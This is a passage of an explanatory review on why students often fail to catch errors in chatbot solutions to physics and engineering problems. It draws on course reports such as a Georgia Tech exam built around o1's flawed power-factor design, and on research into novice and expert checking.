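A student may miss an error, notice it but not report it, or notice it without knowing the right answer. A study that records only reports can't distinguish the first case from the second, and one that records only final answers can't distinguish the first from the third. Recording both separates the three cases better, though not perfectly. The table shows what one could infer if a chatbot gave students the wrong speed for the rolling sphere and offered them a report button.

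| | Student answers 6.26 m/s, or nothing | Student answers 5.29 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No report | Probably did not notice, or had doubts but no better answer | Noticed and moved on, or never used the chatbot's answer |
| Report | Noticed, but could not find the right answer | Noticed and corrected the error |

Li and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how often learners neither adopted an error nor reported it. The estimate assumes that learners who adopted an error always got the practice problem wrong, and that everyone else did as well as the group without errors. Accuracy was 60–66% without errors and 25–30% with them, so under these assumptions learners adopted the error in 50–62% of cases. They reported it in about 15%, which leaves roughly a quarter to a third of cases in which they did neither.

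Both assumptions are doubtful, because learners may spot an error and still get the problem wrong, or adopt one and get the problem right by luck. But the estimate suggests that learners avoided the errors more often than the 15% figure indicates, and that far more than 15% of the errors caused harm.

Learners sometimes let a mistake pass because it doesn't seem worth raising. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students worked with a tutor they believed was either human or an AI. In both cases, mistakes lowered the students' opinion of the tutor, but the students usually explained the mistakes away or played them down.

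One student said a piece of code removed everything from a list except strings of text, when it actually removed the strings. The AI tutor marked this answer as correct. The student realised the mistake only when the tutor showed model answers, and called the tutor's error "expected", guessing that AI "doesn't remember a lot". A study that counted only complaints would miss that this student had noticed the error.

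Students who know that something is wrong can still end up with a false belief. For *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025), researchers designed a programming exercise that GPT-3.5 would get wrong. One student repeatedly asked it to fix faulty code, but none of its solutions worked. The chatbot finally told the student that the original code had no fault, and the student closed the session and ended the experiment.

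Running the code had shown that each wrong solution failed, but it could not produce a correct one. A physics student who doubts a chatbot's answer and cannot derive another has the same problem, with less evidence that the doubt is justified. *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) went on to test shorter answers and explicit statements of uncertainty. These may prompt more doubt, but the student still needs some way to resolve it.

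## Course reports: finding the chatbot's errors as an exam task

An exam can tell students that the chatbot's solution is wrong, so that they only have to find the mistakes, but even that can be hard. The most detailed report, *VArsity* (Talkington and Molzahn, 2025), comes from a power systems course at Georgia Tech taken mainly by final-year undergraduates and first-year graduate students. A question from spring 2025 presented a solution by o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Students had to find all the errors, explain why they were wrong and give a correct solution.

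### The circuit problem

In an alternating-current circuit, some energy only moves back and forth between the source and parts such as coils and capacitors. Engineers call this flow reactive power and measure it in volt-amperes reactive (VAr). FERC's *Principles for Efficient and Reliable Reactive Power Supply and Consumption* (2005), a staff report from the US energy regulator, compares it to the bouncing of a person walking across a trampoline, which takes effort but doesn't move them forward. The power factor is P/√(P² + Q²), where P is the real power and Q the reactive power. Its best value is 1, and at lower values the source must deliver more current for the same useful power.

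In the exam problem, a 100 V source feeds a load that uses a steady 50 W. The load's reactive power varies between −36 VAr (supplying) and 60 VAr (consuming). An inductor (a coil), which consumes reactive power, is always connected, and a switch can add a capacitor, which supplies reactive power. The task is to choose the two components and a rule for the switch so that the lowest power factor at the source is as high as possible. Since the load always uses 50 W, this means minimizing the largest magnitude of the source's reactive power.

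If the load consumes Q_d, the inductor consumes A and the capacitor supplies B, the source has to supply

Q_s = Q_d + A with the switch open, and

Q_s = Q_d + A − B with the switch closed.

Each switch position therefore has one load value at which the source supplies no reactive power. At any other load, the size of Q_s is the difference between the load and that value.

o1 put the zero points at the two ends of the range, −36 and 60 VAr. This requires A = 36 and B = 96. The switch should then close at 12 VAr, halfway between the zero points, where the source has to handle 48 VAr whichever way the switch is set. The power factor there is 50/√(50² + 48²) ≈ 0.72.

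Moving the zero points inwards gives a better design. Suppose the source's reactive power must never exceed m. Each zero point then covers a stretch of load values 2m wide, so the two cover at most 4m. The range is 96 VAr wide, so m must be at least 24 VAr. To reach 24, the two stretches must lie end to end across the range, which puts the zero points at −12 and 36 VAr. In o1's design, half of each stretch covers loads below −36 or above 60 VAr, which never occur.

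| | o1's design | Best design |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zero points | −36 and 60 VAr | −12 and 36 VAr |
| Inductor's reactance | 278 Ω | 833 Ω |
| Capacitor's reactance | 104 Ω | 208 Ω |
| Worst reactive power at the source | 48 VAr | 24 VAr |
| Lowest power factor | 0.72 | 0.90 |

### Checks that the wrong design passes

A student who substitutes o1's numbers back into its equations will find nothing wrong. With the switch open and the load at −36 VAr, the source supplies −36 + 36 = 0. With the switch closed and the load at 60 VAr, it supplies 60 + 36 − 96 = 0. At 12 VAr, the two switch positions give 48 and −48, just as o1 wrote. The units are also right, and the design is better than using neither component, which gives a lowest power factor of 0.64.

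The numbers fit because o1 calculated them from those equations. Its mistake came earlier, when it replaced the problem's requirement (the best worst case) with a different one (no reactive power at the ends of the range). o1's solution described this as "a common approach". Substituting the numbers into the equations can show that they meet o1's requirement, but not that this requirement matches the problem's.

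Trying another design would expose the mistake. If the lower zero point moves from −36 to −30 VAr and the upper one stays where it is, the worst case falls from 48 to 45 VAr. This disproves o1's claim that "one cannot do better", and a student can try it without knowing the best design. Students can't test the rolling sphere solution this way, because that problem is to find a value, not the best of many possible designs.

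Talkington and Molzahn count two further errors. o1 wrote that the source's reactive power would stay "within at most ±60 or ±96" VAr, but under o1's own switching rule the reactive power never exceeds 48 VAr. The larger figures come from switch positions that the rule excludes, so a careful reader could catch this error without questioning the design.

The other error is the claim that nothing better is possible with "a single fixed capacitor and a single fixed inductor". Talkington and Molzahn call this meaningless because the capacitor is switched. But they had asked o1 for "(fixed) values" of both components. If "fixed" refers to the values, the claim is meaningful but false.

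### What the 30 students found

Eleven of the 30 students found all three errors, five found two, seven found one and seven found none. So 19 students (63.3%) missed at least one error. The paper's text gives 66.33%, which doesn't match its table. With a class this small, the 23% who found none is compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 41%.

These counts don't show how many students accepted the design, because Talkington and Molzahn do not report which errors each student found. A student could have caught the ±96 slip and accepted everything else. The counts also don't give a false acceptance rate, because students knew from the question that the solution was wrong.

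Half the class, 15 students, gave the right component values and power factors, and eight of them also gave the right load ranges for the switch. Talkington and Molzahn call this half a marginal majority because they added two rounded percentages to get 51%. In their tables, seven students found no error and eight solved the whole problem, but they conclude that the first group was larger.

Only two students corrected nothing, so at least five of the seven who found no errors must have earned some credit for their corrections. Perhaps they solved parts of the problem from scratch without being able to say where o1 had gone wrong, or perhaps the markers gave credit for correct steps that were already in o1's solution.

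It is also unclear whether reading o1's solution made the problem harder, because the course had no comparison group that worked on the same problem without it. The wrong design may have misled some students, or they may have found the problem difficult anyway.

#### A mistake in the answer key

The published answer key also contains an error: it calls the source's power factor "leading" when the source supplies reactive power and "lagging" when the source absorbs it. Klempner and Kerszenbaum (2004) use the terms the opposite way in *Operation and Control*, a textbook chapter on large generators. So does the appendix to Talkington and Molzahn's paper, which describes a load that consumes reactive power as lagging.

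In the best design, the source absorbs 24 VAr when the load is at −36 VAr, so the source's power factor is leading. When the load is at 60 VAr, the source supplies 24 VAr and its power factor is lagging. The value of 0.90 is correct in both cases. o1's solution was wrong but labelled the load correctly, so a student who trusted the key over the chatbot on this point would have been wrong.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

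One student told the instructors about solving the problem before looking at o1's solution and getting the same wrong answer. The student then didn't know how to proceed. Solving the problem independently is a thorough check, but it failed here because the student and the chatbot had made the same mistake. The student knew in the exam that o1 was wrong, so the match was a warning, but at home it would have looked like confirmation that the answer was right.

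When two solvers agree on an answer, how likely it is to be right depends on how often they make the same mistake. Suppose a chatbot gets 80% of problems right and a student independently gets 60% right. If their answers match in only 5% of the cases where both are wrong, an answer they agree on is right 99% of the time. If their wrong answers always match because both make the same tempting mistake, the figure drops to 86%. If the student also fails every problem that the chatbot fails, it drops to 75%, which is lower than the chatbot's own accuracy.

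Both could have gone wrong here because the problem has two unknown components, so a solver looks for two equations and finds them at the two ends of the range. Talkington and Molzahn suggest that recent models' logical errors may often resemble students' errors. They argue that o1 was not simply repeating a wrong student solution from its training data, because they had written the problem themselves.

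That rules out copying this exact solution, but o1 could still have learned from other problems to set conditions at the ends of a range. One student's account is also thin evidence for a general resemblance, and Tufino and colleagues found that newer models' wrong answers often differed from those of physics students. When the errors do match, teachers can't tell from a wrong solution whether the student copied it or misunderstood the physics.

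### Subtler errors from better models

In autumn 2023, the same course had used GPT-4's solution to a related problem. The load consumed 5 million VAr in the morning, 24 million in the afternoon and none in the evening. One capacitor stayed in the circuit all day, and a switch could add another. The permanent capacitor had to suit both morning and evening, so its best output was 2.5 million VAr, halfway between the two periods' needs. With this choice, the power factor never fell below 0.97.

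Talkington and Molzahn marked 11 places where GPT-4 went wrong. It divided reactive power by frequency and gave the result in ohms, which a check of the units would expose. It calculated 10,000² divided by 24 million as 4,167, when a calculator gives 4.167. It treated the evening as needing no analysis, although the permanent capacitor would still be supplying reactive power.

Of the 28 students in that class, 21 (75%) found all or nearly all of the 11 errors. In 2025, 37% found all three of o1's errors, which is a stricter standard. If finding two of the three counts as nearly all, the 2025 figure rises to 53%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. The students and the problem were also different.

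Correcting the solutions was hard in both years. Ten of the 28 students gave a fully correct solution in 2023, and eight of 30 did in 2025. Students could see from GPT-4's many obvious errors that its solution was bad, but a student who spotted a wrong formula for reactance could still not know how to balance the morning against the evening.

The solutions are better evidence than the class results that o1's errors were subtler than GPT-4's. Checking units or using a calculator exposes several of GPT-4's mistakes, but not o1's central one. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that tools reduced models' calculation errors but not their conceptual ones. Subtler errors in newer models are at most a tendency, since Deutsch and Oca's students rejected 92% of the wrong answers that GPT-5.1, a later model, gave to short concept questions.

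#### A right design, poorly explained

After OpenAI released o3 at the end of the spring 2025 semester, Talkington and Molzahn gave it the same problems. It solved both power factor problems essentially correctly. On the 2023 problem, it worked for about two and a half minutes and wrote a Python program that tried many capacitor sizes. The program's best design used a different switched capacitor from the one o3 had first calculated. o3 then tested both designs, which gave the same lowest power factor.

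On the 2025 problem, o3 produced the best design but a poor explanation. It listed two conditions and then skipped to the numbers with the words "Carrying this out (or by a quick optimisation sweep) gives". One condition is that the reactive power left over at the two ends of the range must be equal. The other is unclear but seems to be that the switch should change over in the middle.

o1's wrong design meets both conditions. It switches at 12 VAr, the middle of the range, and leaves nothing over at either end. The missing condition is that the amount left over at the ends must equal the amount at the switching point. A student who learned the method from o3's answer would have the right numbers, but couldn't use the stated conditions to tell the good design from the bad one.

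o3 also still failed on a third problem, which asked for the equations governing voltage and power in a network with three nodes. It began correctly but made many mistakes when it wrote out the individual equations. GPT-4's answer to the same problem had an error that students could find by counting, because it listed 11 unknowns and only seven equations.

### Exams that don't say whether there is an error

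Students who must decide for themselves whether a solution is wrong may be swayed by how it looks. Many of the student groups that Borse and colleagues studied accepted an AI solution largely because it looked polished and organised.

In the mechanics-of-materials course at Penn State Brandywine, Rape planned a mix of correct solutions, partly correct ones with subtle errors, and ones with basic flaws. Each exam had two solutions to critique and two ordinary problems, and a second version of the exam swapped them. Ten days before the first exam, students saw a sample question and a marking scheme, which gave up to four marks each for finding the errors, explaining them and showing the correct approach.

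This design could have measured both false acceptance and false rejection, but Rape's preliminary results don't separate the marks by how correct the solutions were. The marks for individual questions hint at a difference. Rape had asked Claude for "several errors" in the solutions about the rigid beam and stress concentration. These two questions had the lowest average critique scores of the eight, 17.67 and 18 out of 25, while the other six averaged between 20.4 and 23.25. Difficulty may explain part of this, since the beam question also had the lowest score as an ordinary problem.

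The stress concentration question asked how much a hole and notches raise the maximum stress in a bar. Students had tables for this calculation that Claude's prompt did not include. Even so, this was the only question on which they did worse at judging a solution than at solving the problem.

A student can earn high marks for a critique without finding the main error. One sample response to the beam question earned 9 of the 12 marks. The student correctly objected to Claude's formula for the cross-section of a rod, but also complained that the solution ignored the weight of the beam, which the problem doesn't mention. The student then tried to find the forces from equilibrium alone, as Claude had. This cannot work because the forces also depend on how far each rod stretches.

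In another example, Rape asked Claude to solve a problem about a pin that joins two rods, to include one minor error, and to name the error. The calculation is consistent throughout. The error Claude named was a doubt about whether a 40 mm dimension in the drawing was the width of the pin. If it was, the solution may contain no error, and a student who accepted it would be right.

### Errors that instructors select

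The error in a solution can be ambiguous even when the result is obviously absurd. *Can students spot AI’s physics errors?* describes a task from the Harford class in which someone throws a stone downwards at 0.7 m/s from a height of 2.5 m. ChatGPT used v² = v₀² + 2aΔy with a = −9.81 m/s² and Δy = +2.5 m. It got the square root of a negative number and concluded that the stone never reaches the ground.

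The instructor told students that the conclusion was wrong and asked which of five steps had caused the error. Two of the options were the values for the acceleration and the distance. ChatGPT took opposite directions as positive for these two values, so changing the sign of either one gives the correct speed, 7.04 m/s. A student could choose either option for a good reason, so accepting only one would penalise some students who understood the problem.

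The instructor's choice of errors also affects what students learn about chatbots. Brennan (2024), in *Activity*, describes an exercise in which an instructor questions ChatGPT about a key concept until it makes a conceptual error, then asks students to find and explain the error. Brennan used it in a thermodynamics course at Washington University in St. Louis, partly to teach students how accurate AI is. The exercise can show students what a chatbot's errors look like, but not how common they are, because the instructor discards the correct answers before class.

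## Research on novices and experts: why checking is hard

The 30 Georgia Tech students knew that o1's solution was wrong, but seven found none of its errors. Researchers were studying how novices and experts read physics problems long before chatbots could solve any, and their experiments suggest several overlapping reasons for such failures. Some of these reasons fit chatbot solutions much better than others.

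### Checking draws on the same knowledge as solving

A student who checks a solution has to decide whether its principle suits the problem, which is also the first decision in solving it. *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981) compared how experts and novices make this decision. Eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics sorted 24 mechanics problems, three from each of eight chapters of a standard textbook, into groups that they would solve in similar ways. They could not use pencil and paper, so they had to sort the problems without solving them.

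Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but they sorted the problems differently. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike. All eight paired two problems about rotating discs, and seven paired two about blocks on slopes. The PhD students grouped problems that shared a principle, even if the problems had no objects in common. Six of the eight paired two problems that can be solved with conservation of energy, and six paired two that need Newton's second law. The PhD students also took longer over the first sort, at 45 seconds per card compared with 30, perhaps because they had to think more about each problem to find its principle.

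In a follow-up, two experts and two novices each had three minutes to say everything they knew about certain kinds of problem. Given the label "inclined plane", one expert started with Newton's laws and conservation of energy and said when each applies. One novice listed the angle, the block's mass and height, and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without saying when to use it. Someone checking a solution needs to know when each principle applies, because a solution that misapplies a valid principle may contain no false formulas.

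In another of their problems, a block falls from a height onto a spring, and the task is to find the spring's greatest compression. An expert saw clear before and after states and no friction, and chose conservation of energy. A novice remembered one formula for gravity and one for springs, noticed that both contained a force, and wrongly set the two forces equal: mg = kx, where k is the spring's stiffness and x its compression.

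That equation, mg = kx, gives the point where the two forces balance, but the block is still moving when it gets there. For a 2 kg block that falls 0.5 m onto a spring with a stiffness of 400 N/m, the forces balance at a compression of 4.9 cm, while the greatest compression is 27.6 cm. The wrong answer has the right units, but it doesn't depend on the height of the fall, which should make anyone who notices suspicious. If a chatbot had written mg = kx, though, this novice would have recognized their own method.

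When Chi and colleagues asked eight novices and eight graduate students to circle the words they used to judge how hard a problem was, the two groups circled much the same ones, so the novices had not simply overlooked them. Telling a student to reread the question carefully may therefore not help much if the student doesn't know what the words imply.

These experiments used very few people, and the division into novices and experts is too simple. Mason and Singh, in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses*, repeated the sorting task with whole classes and found a much wider range of expertise among beginners. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that novices could also use principles and that superficial similarities between problems misled experts.

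Sorting cards is also a different task from checking. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Detecting and Correcting Logical Errors in Mathematical Texts*, tested checking directly, though in mathematics. Sixteen students at a selective high school in Shanghai thought aloud while they looked for the logical errors in three short arguments. Eight were very strong at mathematics, and six of those had won prizes in a national competition. The other eight were average for the school.

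In one task, the solver has to find the minimum of 1/x + 2/y for positive numbers x and y that add up to 1. The faulty solution uses two true inequalities, √(xy) ≤ ½ and 1/x + 2/y ≥ 2√(2/(xy)), which together imply that the expression cannot be less than 4√2, about 5.66. But the first becomes an equality only when x = y, and the second only when y = 2x. These conditions can't both hold, so the expression never reaches 4√2. Its true minimum is 3 + 2√2, about 5.83. As with the rolling sphere, each line of the solution is fine on its own.

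All eight strong students found the error in every task. Of the average students, five found it in this task, five in another and two in the third. Only two of the average students went on to solve this problem correctly. All 16 students had learned the mathematics involved, so having met a rule in class was evidently not enough. The strong students did not take reliably more or less time, but they questioned the argument more actively, while the average students tended to follow the text. It is hard to doubt that ability helps, but comparing competition winners with everyone else exaggerates how much.

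This is the explanation that best fits chatbots' conceptual errors. It does not fit misread diagrams, because a student can easily read a diagram more accurately than the model, as most of the Italian students did with the drone.

### Following a derivation takes up attention

According to cognitive load theory, some lessons overwhelm learners because people can keep only a few new things in mind at once. To follow an unfamiliar integral, a student has to remember what each symbol stands for, why the variable changed and what the limits now are. The student may have no attention left to check whether it was the right integral. An expert recognises the whole procedure as one familiar step.

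The best-known evidence concerns worked examples, which are problems with complete solutions. Chen, Mitrovic and Mathews (2016), in *Do Novices and Advanced Students benefit from Erroneous Examples differently?*, summarise several experiments on them. In one experiment on finding faults in electrical circuits, novices who studied worked examples did better than those who started by solving problems. For students who already know a lot, solving problems works better than studying examples.

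Reading a solution takes less effort than producing one. But the examples in the circuit experiment were meant to teach, and a novice who believed every step would have done well. The results therefore don't show whether novices have enough attention left to doubt a solution as they read it.

Luo and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study in which 18 undergraduates and 12 mathematicians read mathematical proofs and judged whether they were valid. The undergraduates spent more of their time on surface features, while the mathematicians kept looking back and forth between consecutive lines, apparently working out the reasoning that the writer had left unstated. This could be because following the text uses up a novice's attention, or because the undergraduates had plenty of attention but did not know what to look for.

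The same doubt applies to *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples* (2021), in which Beege, Schneider and colleagues gave 128 students programming examples with syntax errors, logic errors, both or neither. The novices corrected the syntax errors but rarely detected the logic errors. A reader can find a missing bracket by looking at one line, but needs to know more and keep the program's purpose in mind to find a logic error.

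Cognitive load probably makes long solutions harder to check, which would explain why the trainees in Montevideo who could not follow the integrals said so little about whether the integrals were right. However, the evidence is indirect. A better test would give students with the same knowledge a short solution and a long one containing the same error. If attention is the problem, fewer students should catch the error in the long version.

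### Clear explanations feel like understanding

People have an illusion of understanding when they feel they have understood an explanation but could not use or test it. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding*, Hörnlein and Kulgemeyer (2025) study this illusion in viewers of explainer videos. The clearest experiment on false explanations in physics also uses videos.

For *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two videos about force, each a little over two minutes long. In one, the speaker correctly said that a force makes an object accelerate and that an object can keep moving without one. In the other, the same speaker incorrectly said that moving objects store force and stop when it runs out. Both videos used the same animation style and example, a golf ball that rolls to a stop. A random half of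 the 149 learners saw each video. All were training to be primary-school teachers, and most had given up physics years earlier.

Afterwards they rated statements such as "I understand what force means in physics" on a scale from 1 (full agreement) to 5 (full disagreement). They also took a test on which they could choose correct statements, statements that matched the misconception, or both.

| | False video | Correct video |
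| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief of having understood (1 is strongest) | 1.66 | 1.71 |
| Correct answers chosen, before and after | 48% → 50% | 45% → 63% |
| Misconception answers chosen, before and after | 34% → 65% | 33% → 35% |

The two groups were equally convinced that they had understood. Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had predicted that the false video would produce a stronger feeling of understanding because it agrees with everyday experience, but it didn't. Even so, these learners could not judge whether an explanation was true by whether it made sense to them.

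The learners had no particular reason to suspect a university's video and could not look anything up. A student who has heard that chatbots make mistakes may be warier. The experiment also used an explanation in words, and a multi-step calculation may give readers a weaker sense of understanding. This makes it good evidence about a student who asks a chatbot to explain an idea, but weaker evidence about one who asks for a numerical answer.

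#### Layout and visible working

Solyst, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Children's Overtrust and Shifting Perspectives of Generative AI*, studied what makes a wrong answer persuasive. They showed 26 middle-school girls screenshots of five ChatGPT answers and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Three answers were wrong: a long multiplication, a list of research papers, and instructions for adding a line break to a comment in Google Docs. The girls judged these three answers correct 59% of the time.

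The instructions did best, at 73%. One girl's reason was that "it labels out the steps". Others were impressed by the dates and years in the list of papers. Solyst and colleagues call this aesthetic legitimacy. Girls also trusted the multiplication because ChatGPT had shown its working, which the researchers call perceived transparency.

However, the visible working also helped some girls catch the error. The problem was 32,874 × 34,918, and the paper gives ChatGPT's answer as 1147010, about a thousand times too small. In one of the two workshops, some of the girls saw something odd in the working and did the multiplication themselves. Others followed their example, and only 36% of that workshop accepted the answer. In the other workshop, very few tried the multiplication and 67% accepted the answer.

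None of the tasks involved physics, and the girls were far younger than university students. They also influenced one another, so the judgements of the 26 participants were not independent. Still, the result complicates the idea that students accept errors mainly because nobody asks them to look. Solyst and colleagues asked the girls to look for errors, and most of the girls' judgements were still wrong. The difference between the two workshops was whether the girls did the calculation.

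Dahlkemper and colleagues expected good writing to create the same illusion in physics students, but their correlations could not show that it did.

### Errors that match the reader's own beliefs

A reader notices a false statement when it clashes with something they believe. If they already hold the same false belief, there is no clash. Judging by the video experiment, people may not notice a clash even when they also hold the correct belief.

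After watching the false video, learners chose 65% of the misconception answers, but they also chose 50% of the correct answers, as many as before. Each question had two options of each kind, so the two percentages could add up to at most 100 if nobody chose both kinds on the same question. They add up to 115, so some learners must have agreed both that a moving object needs no force and that it has force stored inside it. Learners who watched the correct video learned the right idea but chose no fewer misconception answers than before.

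A student like this could accept a chatbot's solution that relies on the idea of stored force as readily as a correct one. Warning the student to look for mistakes would not help much, because the student would check the solution against beliefs that contain the same mistake.

Newer models' errors resemble students' misconceptions less than early ChatGPT's did, so shared misconceptions probably explain fewer missed errors now. The exception is when a chatbot's answer agrees with a mistake in the student's own question.

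### Deferring to a source that should know better

Students also defer to a source they consider more reliable than themselves. In *Motivating reflection in problem solving*, Griston and Wilcox (2025) followed quantum mechanics students at the University of Colorado Boulder who could earn back marks by comparing their homework with the official solutions and explaining their mistakes. They wrote detailed case studies of three of these students.

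One of them, whom the researchers call Ari, had calculated a set of energy differences one by one. The official solution calculated the first and used it to get the others, one of which was 16 times smaller. Ari saw that all his values matched the official ones, but he still decided to correct his answer because he "was not getting the 16 times smaller". His work was right, and the two methods differed only in their algebra.

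On another question, Ari could not match his steps to the official ones but was sure he was right because his equations came from the textbook, another authority. Blake, a student with top grades, pointed out three errors in the official solutions over the semester, and in two of those cases he argued that his own answer was right. But he also added comments where he thought he was correct, in case the grader took marks off.

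That last habit is a reason to interpret Ari's behaviour cautiously. He complained that graders were inconsistent and wrote comments as a "safety net", so some of his apparent deference may have been a sensible way to collect marks. Three students are also too few to show how often this behaviour occurs, only that it does.

Deferring to a chatbot is often reasonable. Suppose a student gets 60% of problems right and a chatbot gets 94% right, with independent errors. When their answers differ, the chatbot is right at least 86% of the time. Now suppose another student gets 90% of problems with diagrams right and the chatbot gets 79%, as o4-mini did on textbook problems with images. When their answers differ, the student is right about two times in three. A student who has learned from dozens of text problems that the chatbot is usually right will defer in both cases, and in the second will usually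 give up a correct answer.

Ari's case does not apply directly to chatbots, because official solutions deserve more trust than chatbots do. But some of the statistics learners in Li and colleagues' study deferred to a faulty chatbot for the same reason as Ari.

### Finding mistakes in one's own work

If checking draws on the same knowledge as solving, students should have trouble finding their own mistakes even with help. Physics education researchers tested this in the late 2000s in an introductory course of about 200 students, most of them planning to go into medicine or biology. The students solved a quiz problem, and a week later three groups got photocopies of their solutions and had to circle and explain their mistakes.

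The first problem was a hard one about a roller coaster that runs down from a height and over a bump shaped like a circular arc of radius r. Students had to find the force with which the seat pushes up on a passenger at the top of the bump. They needed conservation of energy to find the speed v, and then Newton's second law for circular motion, which gives a force of mg − mv²/r. A student could fail to use one of these principles, or could use it wrongly, for instance by writing mg + mv²/r. Cohen, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Differences in Diagnostic Skills between Physics Students*, counted how many students fully diagnosed each kind of mistake.

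| Help available | Missing principle, fully diagnosed | Misapplied principle, fully diagnosed | Average diagnosis score (0 to 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outline of the solution and a checklist | 55% | 15% | 0.73 |
| Complete written solution | 35% | 15% | 0.57 |
| Notes and textbook | 40% | 10% | 0.24 |

Most of the other students partly diagnosed their mistakes, so the low percentages don't mean they saw nothing. The percentages for missing principles also rest on small numbers, perhaps six students in the group with notes and textbooks. The contrast between the two kinds of mistake is still striking. A student can see that a whole principle is missing by comparing two pages, but has to understand how a principle works to explain why it was misapplied. Many students had also misread the task and calculated a new mass for the passenger. Among them, 64% of those with the outline and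 checklist recognised this mistake, but only 11% of those with notes and a textbook did.

Unlike chatbot users, these students knew which solution to trust. A student who can't explain how a principle was misapplied, even with a correct solution to compare against, is unlikely to do so with only a chatbot's solution.

The results were better on a second, more conventional problem, in which a person jumps onto a skateboard and rolls up a hill. Mason, Cohen and colleagues (2016) report in *Self-Diagnosis, Scaffolding and Transfer* that students with only the final answer, their notes and a textbook averaged 0.61, about the same as the groups given more help. The textbook contained a similar problem, in which a bullet hits a hanging block and both swing upwards. To use it, students had to recognise that the two problems shared the same principles. Independent checking with a textbook can evidently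 work for novices if the book contains a similar enough problem and they recognise the similarity.

#### Who benefits from the exercise

In *Learning from mistakes*, Mason, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2016) conclude that students with low prior knowledge gained most from diagnosing their own mistakes. In the comparison group, which only listened to an instructor go through the solution, quiz scores predicted scores on a related exam problem (correlation 0.41). The correlation was not statistically significant in the groups that diagnosed mistakes, which the researchers take as a sign that weaker students had caught up.

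That result is uncertain because each of those groups had only 25 to 31 students. In groups that small, even a correlation of 0.35 would not be statistically significant, so the gap between weak and strong students could have stayed about the same.

They also report that the group who struggled with notes and a textbook later scored 51% on the exam problem about circular motion, against 35% for those who had worked from a complete solution. They suggest that the struggle made students study the correct solution more closely once they received it. That may be true, but the earlier analysis gives averages of 47% and 33%, with p = 0.07, and the group with the most help scored 52%. Each group was also a single class, so a difference between classes could explain the result.

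Erroneous examples are worked solutions with deliberate mistakes. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, Große and Renkl (2007) had students explain correct and incorrect solutions to probability problems. The incorrect solutions helped advanced students with new problems quite unlike those they had studied. Novices did significantly better when the researchers highlighted the errors, but highlighting made no difference to advanced students.

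One explanation comes from cascade theory, described in *The influence of the order and congruency*, which holds that people learn when they get stuck, reflect and then repair what they know. A mistake in an example can make readers get stuck, but only if they notice it. If a novice misses the mistake, the example just teaches them something wrong. Highlighting the mistake makes novices get stuck where they would otherwise have read on.

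In their own experiment, on a database query language, Chen and colleagues found that novices benefited from correcting errors. Novices who corrected faulty queries raised their scores on debugging questions from 39% to 88%, while those who studied only correct examples went from 42% to 57%. Each group had only six novices, and the software flagged each faulty query as wrong and checked the corrections. A review of 40 studies, which UMPI's *Wrong answers, right learning* summarises, likewise found that the benefit depends on prompts and feedback, task difficulty and what learners already know. A chatbot's accidental errors are not highlighted and come with no feedback, so novices should not expect to learn much from them.

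### When checking is easier than solving

However, checking a solution is often far easier than producing one. Finding the roots of an equation can take a page of algebra, but substituting a root back into the equation takes a line. Even a weak student might therefore be able to check a chatbot's solution to a problem they couldn't solve.

Students can check the answers to some physics problems by substituting them back into an equation, but this won't reveal a mistake in the equation itself. Suppose someone throws a ball straight up at 12 m/s from a platform 5 m above the ground. Its height after t seconds is 5 + 12t − 4.9t² metres, which is zero at 2.81 s, as a student can confirm with a calculator. If a chatbot takes the throw to be downwards, it writes 5 − 12t − 4.9t² = 0 and gets 0.36 s, which satisfies that equation. To catch the mistake, the student has to compare the answer with the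 situation in the problem. A ball thrown upwards at 12 m/s takes 1.2 s just to reach its highest point, so it can't be on the ground after 0.36 s.

The easiest check is to substitute the answer back into the equation, which tests the algebra between the two. Models now make few mistakes in that algebra, so it is the part of the solution that least needs checking. Other checks test more of the solution.

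| Type of problem | A check that is easier than solving | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time or distance from an equation | Put the answer back into the equation | A wrong equation |
| Currents in a circuit | Add up the voltages round a loop that the solution did not use | A misread circuit diagram |
| Motion under changing forces | Differentiate the answer and put it into Newton's second law | A force left out |
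| Field of a spread-out charge | Replace the charge with a few point charges and add their fields | A misread position |
| Best possible design | Try a slightly different design | A better design of another kind |

The check on electric fields can clearly separate a correct formula from a wrong one. For the charged rod in the Montevideo study, consider a point as far from the end of the rod as the rod is long (d = L). The correct formula gives a field of 0.707 kQ/L² pointing away from the rod, while the plausible wrong formula, for a point in line with the rod, gives 0.5 kQ/L². A student who can't do the integral can replace the rod with two point charges, placing half the charge a quarter of the way along the rod and half three quarters of the way along. These give 0.713 kQ/L² in the same direction, which is within 1% of the correct value and far from the wrong one. The student still has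 to know how to add the fields of two charges and to have read the point's position correctly.

No such shortcut works for checking an explanation in words, such as why scraps of paper gather in the middle of a stirred glass, or for finding a term that the solver never thought to include. In those cases, the student has to decide which physics belongs in the problem, which is most of the work of solving it. Luo and colleagues note that even mathematicians, whose proofs are supposed to spell out every reason, sometimes disagree about whether a proof is valid. The objection therefore holds much better for calculation than for modelling.

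### The difficulty extends beyond students

In 2023, Rein and colleagues published *GPQA*, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. People who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Equally qualified people from other fields, who were novices in the one being tested, got 34%, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely. Guessing would have given 25%. The novices were answering questions rather than checking solutions, but the correct answer was among the four options and they mostly failed to recognise it.

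The best models have since outperformed the experts on that test, and specialists now have trouble checking answers too. In Chandra and colleagues' study, GPT-6 Astra's answers revealed errors in specialists' solutions to problems they had written themselves.

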